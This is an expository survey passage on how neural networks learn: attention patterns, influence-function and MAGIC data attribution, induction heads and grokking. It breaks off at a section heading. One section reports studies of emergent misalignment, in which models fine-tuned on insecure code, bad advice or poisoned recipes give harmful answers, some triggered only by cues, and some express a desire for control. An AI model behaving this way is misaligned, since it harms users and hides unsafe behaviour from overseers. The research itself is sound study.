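Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks where the pattern is known. In the first task, the model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three positions differ between output bits but stay fixed throughout training.

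On parity, a model that attends to only two of the three relevant bits does no better than guessing, because the third bit can reverse the answer. The loss therefore fell in sudden steps, one for each output bit the model solved. At one step, two attention heads switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct positions.

The team then trained the model again, adding a bonus for the correct positions to every head's attention scores before the softmax. The plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost immediately. When each output depended on eight bits instead of three, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but a model with the bonus finished in under 1,000.

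Patterns of medium sparsity were the hardest to learn. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 positions out of 16, but only 560 ways to choose 3. There is only one way to choose all 16, and a head that starts with uniform attention already attends to every position, which may be why the models learned the densest patterns easily. With 32 input bits, they failed on nearly all but the sparsest and densest patterns.

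In the second task, which used cellular automata, the model had to find each cell's neighbourhood within a long sequence and work out which of 256 rules applied. Longer sequences produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps, whatever the sequence length.

Unlike patching, these experiments change training itself. Supplying the correct pattern was enough to remove the delay, and the rest of each task was comparatively easy to learn. This may not hold elsewhere. In Singh and colleagues' network, supplying perfect attention to the previous token left the abrupt transition almost unchanged, because matching and copying still had to develop together. The artificial tasks also use fixed positions, whereas an induction head must find a new position in every text.

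How hard it is to find a sparse pattern also depends on the architecture. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding attention heads usually sped up learning, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. An MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with learned mixing weights for each position, learned the parity task far faster than a transformer but did worse on cellular automata.

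### Why the pattern formed when it did

A bottleneck is the part that is still missing, and it can be missing for several reasons. In the model with three quantities, suppose $a$ and $b$ have reached 1 while $c$ is still 0.01. Setting $c$ to 1 completes the product immediately, but this doesn't show whether $c$ started lower, received less gradient or could grow only after $a$ and $b$ had grown. Patching a checkpoint just before a transition has the same limitation.

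Patching the same attention patterns into much earlier checkpoints would help show when the rest of the network became ready to use them. If they worked thousands of steps before the transition, the rest of the network must have been ready by then. If they worked only in the last checkpoint, several parts probably developed together. Şahin and colleagues tried an extreme version with a different kind of patch, inserting the output of a layer with previous-token heads from step 5,000 into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This is far below the score of a mature induction head, but the three heads that responded most were also among the model's strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training. The starting weights may therefore influence which heads take on the function.

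The differences between seeds in the Pythia experiments show that random choices also affect when a structure forms, but they don't show which choice mattered, because many initial weights differ between seeds.

A solution the network has already learned can also delay a better one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers learned to predict sequences in which each token depended on the one before. They first based their predictions on how often each token had appeared in the context, and only later on how often it had followed the current token. The paper finds evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one. A patch that supplies the final attention pattern would not reveal this delay, because it bypasses the competition between the two solutions.

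The effect of the same training data can also depend on how far the network has developed. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that giving repeated patterns extra weight too early in training delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads, but doing so between steps 4,000 and 5,500 sped it up.

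## Tracing learned structure to training data

Researchers who give repeated patterns extra weight are testing a hypothesis about which data matter. Without such a hypothesis, it is harder to find out which examples mattered. The direct method is to leave out one example, retrain the network and compare the results, but a language model's training set has far too many examples to do this for each one. Influence functions, a tool from classical statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how leaving out an example would change the network, without retraining it.

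### The influence function

The derivation, which Barez and colleagues set out in full, starts from weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. Suppose one example $z$ now gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on that example. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient is zero:

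$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation at $\epsilon = 0$ shows how the minimum moves:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z,\theta^*) = 0$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Solving for the movement and applying the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on any quantity $M$ that depends on the weights:

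$$\mathcal{I}(z) = \frac{dM}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla M^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z)$$

The factor $\nabla\ell(z)$ gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the weights, with a minus sign because training lowers the loss. $H^{-1}$ converts this pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply. $\nabla M$ measures how sensitive the quantity of interest, $M$, is to that change. $M$ is often the loss on a test question, but it can also be a score for a single attention head.

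Each example normally has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. For example, suppose a model with a single parameter $\theta$ is fitted to the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 8 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The best fit is the mean, 2. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the 8 is $2 - 8 = -6$, so the influence of the 8 on the mean is 6. Multiplying by $\epsilon = -\tfrac14$ gives an estimated change of −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean without the 8 is 0.

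The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples. Removing one example also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the size of the true change is $1.5 / 0.75 = 2$. In a larger dataset, the error for a single example is tiny. With 300 zeros and 100 eights, the estimated effect of removing one 8 is −0.01500, and the true effect is −0.01504. But removing all 100 eights again changes the mean by −2, while the individual estimates add up to −1.5, so accurate scores for single examples do not add up to an accurate score for a large group, even in this simple model.

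### Approximating the curvature

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. Neither assumption usually holds for a neural network, whose loss is almost flat in many directions. If the curvature in some direction is 0.001, the formula multiplies any gradient component in that direction by 1,000, so a small error in the curvature can dominate the result.

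The usual remedy is to estimate something more modest. Researchers ask how the weights would change if the example counted slightly more, while the network kept its predictions on the training data, and its weights, close to their present values. The answer has the same form, but with $G + \lambda I$ in place of $H$:

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

$J_i$ describes how the network's outputs on example $i$ change with the weights, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, has no negative curvature for the usual loss functions. The damping term $\lambda$ limits the effect of flat directions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the multiplier of 1,000 falls to about 10. The estimate is then stable, but it describes a small adjustment to the existing network, and retraining from scratch may give a different result.

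$G$ has a row and a column for every weight, so even for a model with 14 million weights it would have about $2 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The K-FAC approximation ignores the curvature between layers and, within a layer, treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients that flow back to the layer's outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. A refinement, EK-FAC, corrects the curvature estimate along each eigenvector of the K-FAC approximation. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to calculate influences in large language models.

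### Following the training run

Influence functions use the weights from a single point in training, while methods such as TracIn follow the training process. A gradient step on training example $z$ changes the loss on a test example by about $-\eta\, \nabla\ell_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla\ell(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step therefore lowers the test loss if the two gradients point in similar directions. TracIn adds up these dot products over several checkpoints to score the training example's influence, without inverting a matrix.

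TracIn leaves out what later training does to the change. If a step alters the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the difference after the next step is $(I - \eta H)\delta$. For plain gradient descent, the effect of extra weight on $z$ at step $t$ on the final value of $M$ at step $T$ is therefore

$$-\eta\, \nabla M(\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta H_s)\right] \nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

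with later steps on the left of the product. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, a hundred further steps shrink the difference to 37 per cent of its original size. Near a saddle, where the curvature can be −1, they enlarge it 2.7 times. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, calculates the equivalent of this product for the optimiser that researchers actually used. It gives the exact first-order effect of each example on one run.

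### Average effects and effects on one run

A third group of methods relies on retraining. Researchers build datamodels by training many networks on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear regression that predicts a network's behaviour from the examples it was trained on. TRAK needs less computation because it treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, compresses the gradients with random projections, and averages over only a few trained networks.

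Biderman and colleagues distinguish the average effect across retrainings, which these methods estimate, from the effect on the run that took place, which MAGIC estimates. Suppose a value starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new number. If the numbers arrive in the order 0, 0, 0, 8, the value ends at 4. Without the 8 it would have stayed at 0, so the 8 contributed 4 to this run. If the 8 had come first, it would have contributed only 0.5 to the final value. Its average contribution over all four positions is 1.875.

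An engineer choosing data for the next model needs to know a training example's average effect across runs, but explaining how an existing model acquired a behaviour requires the example's effect on that model's own run. The two can differ greatly when runs end in distinct clusters, as they did when Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on addition. If removing an example turns success into failure for 5 seeds out of 100 and changes nothing for the other 95, its average effect is small even though it decided the outcome in those five runs.

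### Testing attribution while a skill forms

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested whether MAGIC's scores predict what happens when researchers remove data and retrain. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on data that was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short code traces. The training data included multiplication followed by addition, but the team reserved addition followed by multiplication for the test. The larger model solved all 200 test problems after about a third of its training, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

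To check the scores, the team removed random groups of 512-token training blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss, where 1 means the predicted order was perfect and 0 means it was no better than chance.

MAGIC failed over the full training run of the smaller model. It works backwards from the end of training, and the gradient it carries grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4 per cent growth multiplies a number by about $10^{53}$, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about $10^{38}$. Almost 45 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the gradient's size kept the scores finite, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, too low to distinguish from chance.

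The method worked much better over short stretches of training. The team trained the larger model for 100 more steps from each of four checkpoints, at which it could solve 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems. The median correlation was at least 0.99 at three checkpoints and 0.86 at the 17-problem checkpoint, where the skill was just appearing. A simpler score, which multiplied gradients at the starting checkpoint, had a correlation close to zero on the stretches where the team compared the two methods. The high correlation at the first checkpoint means that individual blocks were already changing the loss predictably before the model could solve any of the test problems.

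However, each of these stretches was a new continuation with fresh data and larger batches. The scores rank only the data in that continuation, not the earlier examples that brought the model to the checkpoint. Earlier data can matter a great deal, even if it contains no arithmetic. When Lee and colleagues gave two of the smaller models the same 800 steps of mathematical training, the one first trained on code solved 130 problems, compared with 26 for the one first trained on web text.

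The ranking of individual blocks was also specific to a single run. When the team changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the old and new rankings never exceeded 0.09. Patterns across the four forms of arithmetic were more reproducible. Worked examples and isolated facts were overrepresented by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks, and by a similar factor among the most harmful 5 per cent. Because they affected the loss strongly in both directions, these results don't show whether the model benefited from them overall.

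The team therefore removed each form completely from a longer continuation, starting from the checkpoint with 17 problems solved. They averaged the results over three seeds.

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

Worked examples were necessary for passing this test, but they were also the only training data written in its format. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, the same models scored up to 99 per cent in familiar notation and at most 2 per cent when the problems were in ordinary English. Removing the worked examples may therefore have reduced the models' familiarity with the answer format more than their ability to do arithmetic. A test written in the style of the code traces would help separate these effects.

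### Which data speeds up induction heads

The same approach can trace a component instead of a skill. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, calculate how each training sample influences a single attention head:

$$\mathcal{I}_h(z) = -\nabla_h f^\top\, \hat{H}_h^{-1}\, \nabla_h \ell(z)$$

Here $f$ is a score for how well the head performs its function, $\nabla_h$ is the gradient with respect to that head's weights only, and $\hat{H}_h$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature for those weights. Because the formula leaves out all other weights, it misses indirect effects, such as when a sample helps an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it depends on.

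The three researchers applied the formula to four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, during the part of training when induction heads and previous-token heads formed. A network in the middle of an abrupt transition is far from a minimum, so the evidence depends on the results of retraining. In one branch they deleted the highest-scoring samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, by ignoring their gradients, and in another they duplicated those samples. Deletion delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random samples had little effect.

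Many of the most influential samples for induction heads were highly repetitive, such as XML tags, LaTeX, code, database rows, and meaningless strings of the same few letters. This fits the heads' copying behavior, which lowers the loss whenever a sequence repeats. Samples selected for one induction head also affected the others.

The heads formed abruptly even though influential samples were spread evenly through training, so no special batch of data triggered them. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in the run, the replacements still worked better than random samples. The heads continued to develop even when a random 95 per cent of samples were excluded from training. These results agree with the clamping experiments, in which the abruptness came from interactions between parts of the circuit.

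Chen and colleagues' models reached similar induction scores in the end, whether the selected samples had been deleted or duplicated. The samples changed only how fast the heads formed, so they were not necessary for the heads, although Chen and colleagues describe them as both necessary and sufficient. The rest of the data still contained plenty of repetition. When Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying altogether, strong induction heads almost disappeared. Strong induction heads may therefore require repetition in general, even though they don't require any particular tenth of the data.

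The structure of the repetitive text seems to matter more than its content. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the smallest model's most influential samples and write programs that generated similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 per cent by the end of the period they studied. In the largest model, patterns from the smallest model worked better than patterns from the largest model itself.

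Duplicating the influential samples also improved in-context learning, measured much as Olsson and colleagues did, and deleting them made it worse. Chen and colleagues regard the joint change as direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning. The experiment shows that the data affected both, but it doesn't show how the data affected in-context learning. The samples could have strengthened the heads, which then improved in-context learning, or they could have trained other components to use the context.

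To separate the routes, researchers could disable the induction heads in both branches and compare in-context learning again. If the extra data still helped just as much, its benefit did not pass through the heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible. Şahin and colleagues' model had only weak induction heads but still learned tasks that required more than copying, which is a reason to take the other route seriously.

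Repetition is one of several data properties that encourage in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan and colleagues trained networks on sequences of images and labels and varied the statistics of the data. In-context learning developed when there were many rare classes and when items came in bursts, so that a class seen once in a sequence was likely to appear again. It was stronger when a label's meaning could change between sequences. These conditions all make the context more useful and memorised facts less useful.

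Under many conditions, networks that learned from context were worse at recalling facts stored in their weights. They could do both when the data had a few very common classes and many rare ones, as natural language does with words. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not learn in context, so these properties of the data were not enough without a suitable architecture.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

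A small amount of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, using "emergent" loosely to mean unexpected.

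Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on two comparison datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset led to broadly harmful answers in their tests. Since the second dataset contained the same insecure code as the original, the code alone was not sufficient to cause such answers. They suggested that the stated purpose matters because it explains why an assistant that isn't malicious would write insecure code.

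Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, reran the comparison and found that part of the effect had been hidden. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were harmful when the same questions were presented as class material. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The stated purpose had partly tied the harmful behaviour to a cue instead of preventing it. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers only 0.3 per cent of the time with the same framing.

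Mixing insecure code with harmless conversations had a similar effect. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to ordinary questions, with and without a requirement to format the answer as Python code.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | Below 0.4 | 25.0 | Below 2.1 | 43.3 |

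Cues related to the subject of the training data also triggered harmful answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A researcher who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that the poisonous recipes had no wider influence. An influence score has the same limitation because it measures only the effect on the quantity $M$ that the researcher chose.

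### Persona features as a possible link

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated how the narrow data leads to the broad behaviour. They found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 2.1 million features, and compared each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning.

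They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the model's activity $h$ as it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Ten features had especially strong effects. A positive $\alpha$ made the original model give harmful answers, and a negative one made the misaligned models behave better. The strongest feature responded to speech by morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm.

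The team proposes that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training data. Bad advice is more probable if a malicious or sarcastic character is speaking, so fine-tuning on it can lower the loss by strengthening such a character, which then affects answers on every subject. Results from reinforcement learning support the idea that the character already existed. Models trained this way still became broadly misaligned, even though a grader gave each answer only a score, which contains far less information than a written example.

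The feature could change before behaviour did. In mixtures of good and bad data, harmful answers became measurable when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already stronger at 5 per cent. The feature may have reflected the kind of hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues later found, although their experiments did not measure it.

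In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the steering tests on four open models. About 20 per cent of the features they selected could produce harmful answers. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of harmful answers to 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Steering in the other direction reduced the rate to about 1 per cent in some misaligned models.

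These tests show that strengthening a feature is enough to produce harmful answers and that changing it can suppress them, but they do not prove that fine-tuning works through the same feature. Vetter and colleagues found that the features fine-tuning changed most were not the most effective for steering, and that some of the features best at producing misalignment were poor at removing it. Strengthening a seemingly unrelated feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced one model's harmful answers from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. If changing any of several features can suppress the behaviour, suppression alone can't identify which one caused it.

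The team also tried to trace the features back to the models' original training data. That data is secret, so they searched a million web documents from a public collection of similar text. The documents that activated the harmful features most strongly included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. But a document can activate a feature even if the model didn't learn the feature from it.

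Fine-tuning on the human-written text of these documents, tidied up and paired with suitable requests, did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. When a language model used the same documents as inspiration for new requests and answers, fine-tuning on those pairs produced a rate of up to 10.4 per cent, with little incoherence. Fine-tuning the same model on synthetic pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of 4.0 per cent. The subject matter therefore contributed to the misalignment, but so did either the question-and-answer structure or the style of machine-written text. The experiment could not separate these two.

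### Rival accounts of emergent misalignment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average fine-tuning prompt in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the prompts in small groups and reported the best layer for each combination, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts.

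Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content also cut the rate of harmful answers by about half on average. Format also limited how widely one internal direction could explain the behaviour. The directions associated with misalignment were similar in models trained on medical and financial advice, but nearly unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its harmful answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing an insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised them to 15.3 per cent.

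Li and colleagues also told unmodified models to act evil, and found no consistent relationship between how harmful an answer was and how far its prompt was from the fine-tuning data. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to a general evil persona. This is good evidence against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but weaker evidence against one that depends on context, since a persona that becomes active near the training data would also produce more harmful answers there. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results as a context-dependent persona. Distance predicts which prompts will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why training on faulty code leads to malice instead of carelessness.

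Other work supports the claim that the original model shapes the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could use the model's activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterward. Fine-tuning also changed the model's activity in overlapping ways on training and test prompts.

Whether the behaviour can be reversed is less certain than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated harmful answers by training a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly quick recoveries in its own experiments, but traces them largely to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper also finds only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

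This is difficult partly because a single rate of harmful answers can cover several different behaviours. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give harmful recommendations. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) separately measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and toxic language, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased.

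Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody has tested the explanations directly against one another. A useful experiment would be to hold the persona features at their original strength throughout fine-tuning. If fine-tuning causes the broad misalignment by changing those features, the model should still learn to write insecure code but answer other questions normally, including those that resemble the training data.

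## Grokking and its rival explanations

Grokking raises the same difficulty as emergent misalignment, because researchers have tested its rival explanations on different networks. A network groks when it fits its training data early but generalises to new data only much later. Power and colleagues first reported this in small transformers trained on arithmetic. In a typical case from *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), a two-layer network learned to add numbers modulo 97, where sums start again from zero at 97. The network trained on a fifth of the 9,409 possible pairs and got all of those right by step 1,000, but it did not reach 99 per cent accuracy on the other pairs until step 33,000.

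Training accuracy cannot rise during that long delay, so an explanation has to identify what is still changing and what drives the change.

### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the best understood case in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs and strong weight decay. The model generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

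The network adds numbers much as a clock does. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hand turns past twelve and carries on. The network represents each number $a$ as an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle. If the angles for the two inputs are $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, the attention heads and feed-forward block then compute the cosine and sine of the total angle:

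$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

To score a possible answer $c$, the output weights turn the total back by the angle for $c$ and add up the results over several frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

with $\alpha_k$ the weight of each frequency. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. This network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if they count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 and the right one 5.

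The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed all frequencies except the formula's five from the logits, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead removed those five from the feed-forward block's output, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. Networks trained from other random seeds used other frequencies, but every network that generalised under weight decay used a version of this algorithm. Zhong and colleagues later found that different architectures and starting weights can lead to qualitatively different algorithms for the same task.

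Because the team knew the algorithm, they could define two progress measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits, so it shows how well the rotation circuit would do alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the rest of the network on the training data, so it shows how much the network still relies on memorisation.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
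|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit therefore forms gradually, well before test accuracy jumps. Two gradual changes can still produce a jump. Suppose that on an unseen pair the rotation circuit favours the right answer by 3 logits, while leftovers from memorisation favour a wrong one by 5. The network answers wrongly, but it will answer correctly once the leftovers favour the wrong answer by only 2, even if neither part has changed abruptly.

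The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during clean-up, which made weight decay an obvious candidate for the cause. But the phases describe what changed inside the network, and several aspects of training could have caused those changes.

### Competition between circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that weight decay determines whether a memorising or a generalising circuit dominates. Once a network fits its data, it can still lower the loss by making its logits larger, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually strengthens the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces the same logits with smaller weights, and weakens the other. Grokking results if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

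The theory also predicts when training should favour the memorising circuit over the generalising one. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every new example it stores, whereas a generalising circuit can handle new examples without growing. Suppose the generalising circuit needs 1,000 units of weight in total and the memorising circuit needs half a unit per example. The memorising circuit then needs less weight than the generalising one below 2,000 examples and more above. This critical dataset size shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

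To test this, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on fewer pairs. Below a certain number of pairs, test accuracy collapsed almost to zero, which they called ungrokking. The threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. They also trained 200 new networks on datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, where the two circuits should be closely matched. At least six settled at an intermediate test accuracy, such as 83 per cent.

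Ungrokking is strong evidence because the team predicted both that the collapse would happen and that it would not depend on the strength of weight decay. But it concerns which circuit the network ends up using, and doesn't explain why the generalising circuit takes so long to form. In the team's simplified model, that circuit forms slowly because they gave it smaller starting weights. They list why it forms slowly in real networks as an unsolved problem.

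### Starting weights and feature learning

*Omnigrok* (2022) offers another explanation, based on the size of the weights before training. It proposes that networks generalise best when their weight norm, the length of the vector of all the weights, is in an intermediate range. Test loss plotted against the norm is U-shaped, while training loss is L-shaped because networks with large weights can fit the training data whether or not they generalise. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data while its norm is far above the good range, and generalise only later, as weight decay slowly brings the norm into that range.

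This predicts that rescaling the starting weights can create or remove grokking. Researchers have done both, including on data other than arithmetic, which is good evidence that the size of the starting weights can be a cause. However, networks can grok without their weight norm falling. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the norm rose during grokking.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) argues that large weights matter because they put the network in the lazy regime described earlier. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, and generalises only after it has learned better ones. On this account, grokking requires initial features that suit the task badly and a dataset of intermediate size, with too few examples for those features to generalise but enough for the network to learn useful ones eventually.

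The decisive case is a small polynomial regression model that, according to Leon's *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay. This result conflicts with *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), which states that classifiers can grok without weight decay but that no regression model is known to. The lazy-to-rich account does not predict how long the delay will be, and it provides little information about Adam, the optimiser used in many of the standard examples.

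### Numerical limits of the softmax

A fourth proposal explains why many networks fail to grok without weight decay. After fitting its data, such a network keeps enlarging its logits. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1 because of rounding. If the right answer's logit exceeds that of its only serious competitor by more than about 17, the softmax therefore gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. The gradient for the right answer's logit is that probability minus 1, so it becomes zero and learning can stall.

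*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse. If softmax collapse prevents grokking, more precise arithmetic should restore it. Calculating the softmax in 64-bit precision led to grokking on the standard tasks without any regularisation, as did replacing the softmax's exponential with a function that grows more slowly. The experiments identify an obstacle that weight decay normally removes by keeping the logits small, but they don't explain why generalisation takes so long once the obstacle is gone.

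Rounding may not explain every failure to grok either. Nanda and colleagues' network did not grok without regularisation, even though their ordinary runs presumably calculated the loss at a higher precision, since they mention lowering it for a separate test.

### Testing weight decay

If weight decay is necessary for grokking, networks trained without it should never generalise late. Three experiments varied the strength of weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained transformers with only 12,000 weights to add modulo 10. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on two or three tasks at once, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) used addition modulo 31 with five seeds per setting.

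| Experiment | No weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 10 | 20% of runs grok | 27% grok at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0 |
| Two or three tasks | No grokking | About 98,000 steps (two tasks) or 152,000 (three) at 0.1; 28,000–45,000 at 0.2–0.3 |
| Addition modulo 31 | No run groks in 15,000 epochs | Every run groks up to 0.003; at 0.01 the network cannot fit its training data |

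Weight decay matters in all three, but in the first it is neither necessary nor sufficient. It is also useful only within a narrow range that depends on the rest of the training procedure, which can mislead researchers who compare architectures. In Manir and Rupa's early runs, transformers seemed to take 2.18 times as long to grok as networks without attention. After they corrected the training settings, including weight decay, the ratio was 1.11.

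Networks can also grok with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, in place of weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues made this change, their network grokked in all three seeds at two of the three dropout rates they tried. Penalising the absolute size of the weights never produced grokking in their experiments. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout and weight decay both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the rotation algorithm requires.

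*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay after a network had grokked a task with nested brackets. Accuracy fell by only 0.009, and the paper concludes that weight decay drives the later compression of the weights but not generalisation itself. The experiment supports only part of that conclusion, because it shows only that the finished circuit persisted without weight decay for the length of the test. To learn whether the circuit needed weight decay to form, researchers would have to remove weight decay during the delay before generalisation.

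### Why the delay scales with weight decay

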